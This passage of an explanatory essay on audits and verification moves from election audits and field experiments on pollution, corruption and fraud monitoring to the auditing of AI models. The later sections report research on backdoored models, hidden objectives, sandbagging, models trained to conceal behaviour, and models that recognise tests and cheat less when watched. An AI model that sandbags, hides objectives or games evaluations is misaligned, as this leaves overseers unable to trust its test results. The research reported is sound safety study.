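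These errors also weaken the case for a full hand count of every race, which some people who distrust sampling want. After Texas rolled dice for its audit, the activist Joe Oltmann wrote that "A dice roll is not an audit", as Radcliffe reports. Statistically he is wrong. With a 12-point margin, a polling audit would need about 415 ballots on average for a 5% risk limit, whether the state had 100,000 voters or ten million. But many people can't judge that claim themselves, and some of their doubts are about other things. Another critic of the Texas audit wanted officials to check the citizenship of everyone who had voted. A recount can't show whether voters were citizens, because it treats every ballot in the box as valid.

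An audit also can't make politicians accept its result. Cris Feldman, a lawyer who has defended Democratic candidates in election disputes, told Houston Public Media that he didn't doubt the outcome of the Texas audit, but that whether politicians accepted it mattered more than the audit itself (*Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election*, 2026). Georgia has counted its 2020 presidential votes several times, but *Brad Raffensperger, known for a tense call with Trump, will soon leave* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that some conservatives, including members of the State Election Board, still have questions about Fulton County.

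### Germany's test of what citizens can check

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court required more than software independence in a ruling of 3 March 2009. About two million people had voted on Nedap machines in the 2005 parliamentary election. The machines stored votes only in electronic memory, so voters had to trust that their votes were recorded and added correctly.

The court held that elections must be public, and that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without expert knowledge. Government experts had examined sample machines before approving them, but the court ruled that this could not replace a check by citizens. It let the election result stand because there was no evidence that the machines had malfunctioned. It also did not rule out electronic voting if citizens could check the result some other way, for example with a paper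 record.

This standard conflicts with cryptographic voting. In a typical design, each voter gets a receipt for her encrypted vote and can find that vote on a public list. The authority then publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it counted the list correctly. Rivest classes such systems as software-independent. They also allow some checks that paper doesn't. A voter can check that her own vote reached the list, and anyone can check the total for the whole country, whereas someone watching a hand count sees only one room.

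But a citizen without training can't tell why a valid proof means that the count is right. It took specialists to find the flaws in the Swiss system that let false counts pass every check. Supporters of cryptographic voting can reply that she may choose an expert she trusts, or run checking programs from several rival organisations. That is much better than relying on the government's experts, but it still doesn't seem to meet the German standard, which requires that she be able to check the count without expert knowledge. An election authority could use both methods, offering cryptographic receipts to those who want them and counting paper ballots where anyone can watch.

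Citizens can check some of a risk-limiting audit without training in statistics. Few could prove that T, the audit's test statistic, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 when the reported result is wrong. But they can watch the dice being rolled and the ballots being inspected, and Lindeman and Stark stress that the arithmetic needs only pencil and paper. If the audit doesn't confirm the result, it ends in a full hand count, which requires no statistics.

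### Venezuela's tally sheets

Outsiders can sometimes check a national result even when the authorities refuse to cooperate. In Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024, each voting machine printed a tally sheet of its totals when the polls closed. Poll workers and party witnesses signed the sheets, and the witnesses were entitled to copies.

After Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, the electoral authority announced that President Nicolás Maduro had won with about 51% of the vote, but it never published the totals for each voting machine. The opposition had organised its witnesses to collect the tally sheets that the machines printed, and it put scans of more than 80% of them online. On those sheets, the opposition's candidate, Edmundo González, had about 67% of the vote and Maduro about 30%. The Associated Press processed nearly 24,000 of the images and found 6.9 million votes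 for González and 3.1 million for Maduro.

The missing sheets could not plausibly have changed the winner. If the published sheets covered 80% of all votes, a 37-point lead among those votes would equal about 30% of the total. Maduro would still have lost if he had received all of the remaining 20%. Outsiders didn't need a random sample to conclude this, because they had most of the records.

They did need the sheets to be genuine. The government called them forgeries, but each carried signatures, a QR code and other security features. A United Nations panel of experts examined a small sample and found all the features of the original documents. The authority could have answered the charge by publishing its own totals for each machine, which anyone could then have compared with the sheets.

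The sheets show that the national total was false, but not that each machine counted its own votes correctly. Checking that would require the paper slips that the machines printed and voters put into ballot boxes. Despite the evidence from the sheets, the supreme court upheld Maduro's victory, and he began a new term in January 2025.

### Independent records outside elections

Paper ballots are useful because voters make or check them before the software counts them, and because they contain everything needed to work out the correct result. Even elections don't always have such records. Rivest describes electronic poll books, which list who has voted. If they keep no paper record, nobody can check whether the number of ballots matches the number of voters without trusting the poll book's software.

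Some other systems already have a good equivalent of the paper ballot. A machine that marks multiple-choice exams reads the same kind of sheet as a ballot scanner, so an exam board could audit its results in almost the same way as an election. A court can read the number plate in a speed camera's photograph for itself, though not the speed. Bank customers have statements, and the bank at the other end of each payment has its own record.

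An auditor can recalculate how much a household should have received from the benefits agency, because payslips, rent contracts and tax records exist outside the agency's software. But a claimant usually has no record of her risk score. The agency could send her a dated copy of the score and its inputs as soon as the software calculated it. A claimants' association could then collect these copies and check them together, as Venezuela's opposition did with tally sheets. The association would learn only about the claimants who took part, and it would have to protect their private information.

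An employer that uses hiring software can keep the applications and let an auditor run them again, which would show whether the software applied the same rule to everyone. Unlike a vote recount, this can't establish the right answer, because there is no record of how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. Advertising is harder to check from outside, because volunteers can save the adverts they see but only the platform has a complete record of who saw what.

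Language models have no equivalent of the paper ballot for most of what they do. Users can save their conversations, and a company could publish commitments to its logs, so that outsiders could later establish what the model had produced. But an open-ended question may have no agreed right answer to compare with the output. Even a complete set of conversations would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger nobody had used.

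## Field experiments on auditors and public observers

Paper ballots, proofs and public logs give outsiders something to check, but an auditor may still report falsely, and an operator may ignore an honest report. Researchers have studied both problems in field experiments, sending auditors or observers to randomly chosen factories, villages or polling stations and comparing these with the rest. Because the choice is random, a large difference between the two groups is good evidence that the auditors or observers caused it.

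### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the plant's air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

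The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which ran for two years, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report concluded.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
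4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and measured pollution in both groups. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just under the legal limit, where it passes without looking suspiciously low. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

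| System | Auditors' reports | Engineers' repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for these particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

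About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than in the comparison group. Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because only they had much to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where they found it below one and a half times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

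### Which change made the difference

Each plant received either the whole package or none of it, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. A higher fee achieves little without re-checks, because an auditor can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. Re-checks only weakly deter an auditor who needs a reputation for leniency to get more work. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

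There is some evidence about individual parts of the new system. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after one of their readings at such a plant had recently been re-checked unexpectedly. Re-checking 20% of readings is enough to worry an auditor who cheats often. If each plant has a one in five chance of a re-check, an auditor who invents the readings for ten plants has an 89% chance of being re-checked at least once.

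The old system already had safeguards like those commonly proposed for regulating auditors. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. These rules didn't produce honest reports while plants chose and paid their auditors. But a legislature that introduced only random assignment couldn't count on an 80% fall in false reports.

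### Government audits and village meetings

Governments can also send their own auditors. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with public money. Village officials bought the materials and hired the workers, so they could inflate bills or pocket wages. Normally, a project had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Officials in 283 villages learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a village meeting. Olken chose these villages at random by subdistrict, because news of an audit might also affect officials in neighbouring villages.

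To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate the materials used, and surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The researchers also built test roads to find out how much material is normally lost during construction. On average, 24% of reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, which implies a fall from about 28% to 20%.

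So much may still have been missing partly because the auditors mostly found procedural faults, which would rarely have been enough to convict anyone. Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to relatives, perhaps as a substitute for stealing.

Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. In about a third of the villages, his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. In another third, they sent anonymous comment forms with the invitations. The invitations raised attendance by about 40% and made open discussion of corruption more likely, but neither method reduced total missing spending by a statistically significant amount.

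The invitations did reduce missing wages. Olken argues that villagers had a strong reason to check their own pay, whereas anyone who noticed missing gravel could leave it to others to complain. Materials accounted for three-quarters of spending, so the overall effect was small. The comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools handed them out. When the village government was involved, local elites could steer the forms towards their supporters.

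In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. The lotteries picked some municipalities more than once. The economists Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared these with municipalities facing their first audit, and estimated in 2018 that an earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8%. In Indonesia, the amount of missing money fell by about 30%. The two studies measure corruption differently, but the Indonesian officials also knew that an audit was coming, while the Brazilian mayors knew only that another one was possible.

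### Observers at the count

Randomly assigning observers can also show how much fraud there is, because observers prevent some of it where they are present. In Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011, independent observers went to 156 randomly chosen polling stations among Moscow's 3,164. In *Field experiment estimate of electoral fraud in Russian parliamentary elections*, Enikolopov, Korovkin and colleagues (2012) estimated from the results that the actual share of the city's vote for United Russia, the governing party, was at least 11 percentage points below the official figure.

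The 11-point gap is a minimum estimate of fraud because observers may not prevent all of it at the stations they watch. Fraud moving from those stations to others could explain little of the gap, because if stations are of similar size, spreading 11 points from 156 stations over the other 3,008 would add only about half a point to each. According to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow*, the result can't be applied outside the city, but a loss of five points nationwide would have cost the party its majority in parliament.

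Callen and Long (2015), in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, tested a cheaper method in Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election. Polling staff counted the votes, wrote the totals on a results form and sent copies to a provincial centre, where officials could alter the numbers while adding them up. The researchers photographed the forms at the polling centres and compared them with the final figures. The two should have matched, but they differed at 78% of the polling centres.

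The experiment covered 471 polling centres in 19 of the country's 34 provinces. At 238 randomly chosen centres, the manager received a letter explaining that someone would photograph the results and compare them with the final count. The letter cut the rate at which candidates' representatives stole or damaged election materials from 18.9% to 8.1%. It also reduced votes for politically powerful candidates from about 21 to about 15 per polling location.

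The researchers also estimated that the letter led to between 9 and 17 fewer votes being changed for candidates with connections to the official in charge of adding up the province's votes. The range is wide because the letter affected which results the researchers could compare. Even so, the cause of the improvement is clearer here than in Gujarat, because the researchers varied only the letter. It worked by warning officials that somebody would have an independent copy of a record they might want to change.

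Less fraud may also improve trust. In *Election Fairness and Government Legitimacy in Afghanistan*, Berman, Callen and colleagues (2019) found that a randomly assigned measure against election fraud made people more likely to consider the country a democracy and more willing to report insurgents to the security forces.

### Cheating that moves elsewhere

*Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology* (2018) warns that officials may predict where observers will go and commit fraud elsewhere. An experiment in Ghana measured how much this displacement matters. Before the 2008 election, the country's electoral commission expected to register 800,000 new voters but registered nearly two million. Some of them had only lost their voter cards, but the two main parties accused each other of transporting supporters to register illegally.

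Ichino and Schündeln (2012), in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, worked with a coalition of Ghanaian observer groups. They randomly chose 13 constituencies to receive observers and 26 to receive none. Within the 13, they randomly selected 77 electoral areas, about a quarter, for unannounced visits. They then measured how much the voter register had grown since 2004 in each of the study's 868 electoral areas and found an average increase of about 26%.

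In a comparison that ignores where the observed areas were, the register grew 1.6 percentage points less in areas with observers than in other areas of the same constituencies, a difference that could be chance. But the comparison areas were absorbing some of the registrations that observers had driven away. Once Ichino and Schündeln allowed for this, they found that an observer reduced growth by 3.5 points in the observed area, and that each observed area raised growth by 2.7 points in other areas within five kilometres. Having observers in a constituency also seemed to reduce growth throughout it by 4.1 points, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.086).

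| Type of electoral area | Growth compared with constituencies without observers |
|---|---|
| Observer, no other observed area within 5 km | −7.6 points |
| Observer, one other observed area within 5 km | −5.9 points |
| No observer, one observed area within 5 km | −1.4 points |

Party agents who met an observer probably took people to another registration centre nearby. Ichino and Schündeln measured growth in the register, which includes legitimate registrations, so they considered whether observers had instead made officials stricter. But officials asked for identification about as often where observers had visited as elsewhere, and stricter officials would not explain the extra growth at nearby centres.

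Displacement offset only part of the effect. The researchers estimate that the observers prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies. The same effects nationwide would mean about 87,000 fewer registrations, in a year when fewer than 50,000 votes decided the presidency. The researchers caution that the study's constituencies were not a representative sample.

In Afghanistan, by contrast, fraud seems to have fallen at nearby centres too. A letter to one polling centre was associated with a further reduction of about seven votes for connected candidates at centres within a kilometre. This may be because a manager who heard about a neighbour's letter couldn't tell whether anyone would photograph his own results, whereas a party agent in Ghana could see that a registration centre had no observer. If so, a few checks can protect many places, provided that nobody can tell which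 places will go unchecked.

Where observers are easy to see, they need to cover enough places that moving the fraud elsewhere isn't worthwhile. The number needed probably varies between elections. Researchers can estimate it by varying coverage at random, as they did with 1,000 of the coalition's 4,000 observers in Ghana's 2012 election, according to EGAP's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*.

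### Applying the results to software

None of these experiments involved software, but an auditor of the benefits agency's score could face the same temptation as an auditor in Gujarat if the agency decides whether to rehire them. A regulator could assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund (a later section discusses who funds the assessors of AI companies). But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they used standard methods to measure the same pollutants at every plant. Random assignment would do less if only two or three firms could examine a system, or if each needed months to learn how it worked. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors who face such start-up costs should stay with a client for longer than a year.

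Re-checks worked in Gujarat because engineers could measure the same chimney again, typically ten days after the auditor. A fixed score like CNAF's is even easier to re-check, because a second auditor who submits the same claims should get exactly the same scores, whereas a plant's pollution varies from day to day. A language model is harder to re-check, because it may answer the same question differently each time and its developer may have replaced it since the first audit.

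A mismatch could then mean that the first auditor lied, that the model had changed, or that the operator had recognised one of the auditors and given special answers. Gujarat had a similar problem because plants knew their audit dates in advance and could run their pollution controls harder on those days. An honest auditor would then have reported a low reading and might have lost pay when the engineers found a higher one.

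Software auditors who are paid a bonus for accuracy could likewise lose it because an operator deceived them. To prevent this, the operator could commit to one version of the model, sign every answer it gives to an auditor, and prove that each answer came from that version. If the auditor altered an answer, the signature would no longer match.

A bonus for accuracy also requires a right answer, and unlike pollution readings, many assessments of a language model's replies don't have one. Two honest auditors might disagree about whether a model's medical advice is dangerous, and paying them more when they agree would encourage each to report what they expect the other to find.

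The Afghan method could transfer more easily. A claimants' association could collect dated copies of scores and warn the agency that it would compare some of them with the official log. The agency wouldn't know which records it could change undetected. But the Indonesian results suggest that claimants would mostly check their own scores, as villagers checked their own wages. Few would have a reason to test whether the score wrongly flags one group more often than another, so that work probably needs paid auditors.

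An audit may also displace activity to areas it doesn't cover. Officials might open more investigations without using the score, so the auditor should count those as well. Similarly, an AI company might test its main product carefully while offering a less closely examined model through another service.

Re-checks are least useful for finding hidden behaviour. If neither auditor looks for a backdoor, their reports will agree and both will earn the full bonus. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer tests a monitor by secretly changing something and seeing whether the monitor reports it. They didn't need to do this in Gujarat because pollution already varied enough for re-checks to expose invented readings. With software, someone testing auditors can plant a fault and see who finds it.

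## Controlled tests of auditors on AI models with planted behaviour

An auditor who reports no hidden behaviour in an AI model may have missed something. In an ordinary audit nobody can check this, because nobody knows everything the model does. Researchers therefore test auditors with auditing games, in which a red team trains a model to behave in some unwanted way and a blue team searches for the behaviour without being told what it is. The researchers then compare the blue team's findings with what the red team planted.

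Researchers were planting behaviours in models slightly before these games began. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models backdoors and showed that standard safety training didn't remove them. They knew what they had planted, and later researchers wanted to know whether an auditor without that knowledge could find such a behaviour.

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from the system that graded it, even by giving bad answers, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of auditors found the hidden objective. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only black-box access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this difference as evidence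 that access matters. The result is suggestive, but if one of the four teams was going to fail regardless of access, there was a 25% chance that it would be the one with black-box access. The experiment also can't show whether the weights or the training data helped more.

### Why some of the models must be clean

A blue team that calls every model suspicious will flag every model that has a planted behaviour. To see whether a team can tell these models from clean ones, researchers also need to give it clean models and count how often it flags them.

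Let d be the share of models with a hidden behaviour that the team flags, and f the share of clean models that it flags, its false-alarm rate. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a probability π that a model has a hidden behaviour. If the team then reports that it found nothing, that probability becomes

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

Suppose the probability π that a model has a hidden behaviour is 10% before the audit, and the team catches 75% of hidden behaviours. If the team never raises a false alarm, a report of "nothing found" lowers the probability to 2.7%. If it flags half of all clean models, the same report lowers the probability only to 5.3%. If it flags 75% of them, the probability stays at 10% and the outsider learns nothing from the audit. The game with the hidden objective used no clean models, so it gives a detection rate but no false-alarm rate.

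### Models that underperform on purpose

Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. A model that sandbags, meaning that it performs below its real ability on those tests, might therefore be released with too few safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran auditing games with outside researchers to study this problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial game, in which the red team made only a token effort to win, and a harder final game in two rounds.

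In each game, two of the five models underperformed and the other three were clean. The researchers could prove that a model was underperforming because a secret password restored its full ability. Some of the clean models had odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. The blue team of three or four people could compare each model with a weaker one that they knew to be clean.

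| Round | Underperforming models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trial game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final game, no training allowed | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final game, training allowed | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The blue team's detection rate was the same in every round. It did fairly well in the trial and worse than chance in the final game, but this difference shows only in its results on the clean models.

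In the first round of the final game, the team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. It concluded that only one of the five models, Cedar, was fit to deploy, but Cedar was one of the two that underperformed. The team also assigned each clean model a probability above 90% of underperforming, although the scoring rules gave the team a reason to exaggerate. One clean model was a copy of the weak model that the team used as its trusted reference, but it had been padded to look larger. The team expected more from a larger model, so the copy's ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

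Three false alarms out of three clean models don't give a precise false-alarm rate. A team that flags 37% of clean models would still flag three out of three 5% of the time. These clean models were also meant to look suspicious. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are too few for statistical guarantees.

In the second round, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test, and the team correctly identified Cedar as underperforming. But the team cleared Oak, the other underperforming model, which it had previously suspected. It had run out of time to train Oak on the one test where Oak underperformed. When the researchers ran that training after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

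The same training raised one clean model's score on a hard science test by ten points, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was holding back. Someone who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to settle that question. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on examples of the task before measuring its ability. This requires permission to train the model and correct answers to train it on, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. The researchers also warn that underperformance created with passwords may be unusually easy to undo.

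### An automated investigator and 56 models

People can't play the same auditing game twice, because after the first time they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human team with an AI agent that can start afresh for every game. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with public weights. One version flatters every user, one invents citations, and one subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers made 56 models in all, four for each behaviour. They planted the behaviour by training the model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

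The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if another AI model judged any of them correct. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text, with automated prompts | 58.0% |
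| Letting the model write the user's messages, with automated prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with automated prompts | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

"Automated prompts" are a varied set of prompts that another AI model wrote for the agent. Without them, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone.

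How the researchers trained the model affected the agent's success as much as the tool did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing, and there no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool's lead came from the models trained on documents, where the agent succeeded with it more than 80% of the time. A developer who tested the tool only on those models would badly overestimate it. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that has developed unwanted behaviour by accident.

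Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but slightly reduced it on models with the stronger training. The agent often failed to use good evidence from these tools, so the result may not count against Casper and colleagues' argument that auditors need white-box access. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks activations down into labelled concepts. For a model that cheated on programming tests, it showed concepts related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The honesty tool made models produce false confessions, and the agent investigated those instead. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. The human blue team had a similar problem with Cedar. Measurements of its activations correctly indicated deception, but the team didn't trust them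 enough to act. Auditors may need better ways to interpret internal evidence before more access helps them much.

AuditBench has no clean models, and its scoring ignores wrong guesses, so an agent that makes nine false accusations and one true one gets full marks. The 58% is therefore a detection rate for an investigator who knows there is something to find. Using it in the formula for a report of "nothing found" also requires a matching false-alarm rate.

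### Trading access for data and computing power

Companies often refuse auditors deeper access in order to protect trade secrets, so it would be useful to know whether auditors could make up for this with more queries or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues measured all three together. (Cen had earlier defended black-box access as a minimum, with Alur.) Their auditor is a probe, a small neural network that learns to do one audit task from labelled examples. They trained it repeatedly with different combinations of resources:

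- **Access:** the model's output alone, then the numerical scores behind the output, then its hidden layers, one at a time from the output back towards the input.
- **Data:** the number of queries to the model.
- **Compute:** the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

They then drew contour lines through the combinations that performed equally well. Where a contour slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another.

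In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data to have a wide range of gaps, and tested the probe on 253 held-out classifiers. In the second task, the probe had to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the decision while looking plausible. This task used another 1,500 small classifiers. In the third, the probe had to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The lies came from an existing dataset in which the models were instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively.

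For the second and third tasks, the table reports AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer or lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Task | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error) | Falls 1–3 points | Falls 4–10 points | Falls 2–10 points |
| Manipulated answers (AUROC) | Rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Rises up to about 100 queries per model | Little change beyond the smallest probes |
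| Lies (AUROC) | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each later one at most 0.01 | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

Access beyond the model's outputs hardly matters for measuring the fairness gap, because the gap is a difference between two averages of those outputs. The main difficulty is getting enough outputs. More queries reduce the sampling error, and a larger probe makes better use of them. This assumes that the operator answers honestly.

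When the operator may be lying, an auditor can't tell from a yes or no which input produced it, so a probe given only the decision did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. The hidden layers retain traces of the real input, and the first layer retains some that later ones lose. Black-box audits can still work against manipulation when the auditor already knows the right response to some queries, as with the canaries in Godinot and colleagues' audits, but this probe had no such knowledge. The simulated developer handed over genuine activations, though from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might fake the activations too, and an auditor would then need a more capable probe or a proof of where they came from.

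The probe detected lies slightly better with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer (0.92) than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. How far more data could replace access to hidden layers varied between models. From the text of the replies alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, and for Mistral more data could make up for the missing layers. A legal standard for access based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

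These high scores apply to the kind of lie the probe was trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested it on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew something when a user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, where a model under similar pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the score fell to about 0.5 for two of the three models tested. More access made the probe slightly worse at detecting these lies, and when it had access to hidden layers, more data usually reduced its scores on new kinds of lie.

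The likely reason is overfitting. A hidden layer contains a lot of detail, some of which may reflect the instruction to lie in the training examples. A probe that relies on this detail will do very well on similar examples and badly when a model lies without an instruction. The simpler numerical scores behind the output contain less of this detail, so what the probe learns from them carries over better. Detecting unknown behaviour is like detecting a new kind of lie, because nobody can give the auditor labelled examples of it. Even the in-distribution figures may be slightly too high, since Goyal and colleagues' contour charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor couldn't know which run was best.

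### Models that recognise a test

Tests are useful only if a model behaves in them roughly as it would in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. A model with this ability might behave differently in tests, as Volkswagen's cars did when their software detected an emissions test, even if nobody programmed it to.

One way to measure how well models recognise tests is to ask them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models to judge whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three companies' families scored highest. Asking probably gives an upper limit on how often models recognise tests in practice, because a model that can recognise a test when prompted may not think about it otherwise. Looking for remarks about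 tests in a model's written reasoning gives a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

Companies now report such measurements in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model had significant evaluation awareness, which the model did not always put into words. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models have gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

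The system card for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, released in November, has a more worrying figure. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internals examined transcripts from automated audits. In 43% of them, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32%, 35% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that the card barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows only that 43% of transcripts show these signs can't tell in which direction to correct the results.

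*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test that offered models an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards (thezvi, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. That fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the model was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Peralice calls the work very tentative. It used one test environment and one added line, which peralice chose as the most revealing of the prompt changes in an earlier post.

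Fable 5.2 also looked unusually honest across peralice's wider set of such tests, cheating about 10% of the time compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it exploited weak scoring in an ordinary programming task. After looking more closely, peralice suspected that the two models lie and exploit weak scoring about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 has mainly become better at not cheating in tests designed to tempt it.

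Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 24% of the real ones.

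A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 23% of the time when they thought they should resist malicious instructions, which gave them a reason to ignore the warnings. The researchers caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

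Another method is to suppress a model's awareness of being tested and repeat the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by weakening the internal representations connected with recognising tests. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, according to the system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The ordinary tests may have made the model look safer than it was. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be equally suspicious of a real criminal. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

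All this weakens the rule of three, which would put the failure rate below 0.1% after 3,000 tests without a failure. If the model's behaviour in 43% of the tests was affected by knowing it was being tested, only 1,710 tests count, and the limit rises to about 0.18%. Even that is too optimistic, because the remaining tests aren't a random sample. Staged temptations are probably easier to recognise as tests than routine tasks are, so the auditor is likely to have to discard the tests she cares about most.

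OpenAI could measure the difference between tests and real use because it had records of both. An outside auditor would have to get the records of real use from the company, and would need some assurance that the company hadn't selected or edited them.

### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise during ordinary training. The AuditBench models had brief extra training on one specific behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small and readable part of a model's internals. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might be more spread out.

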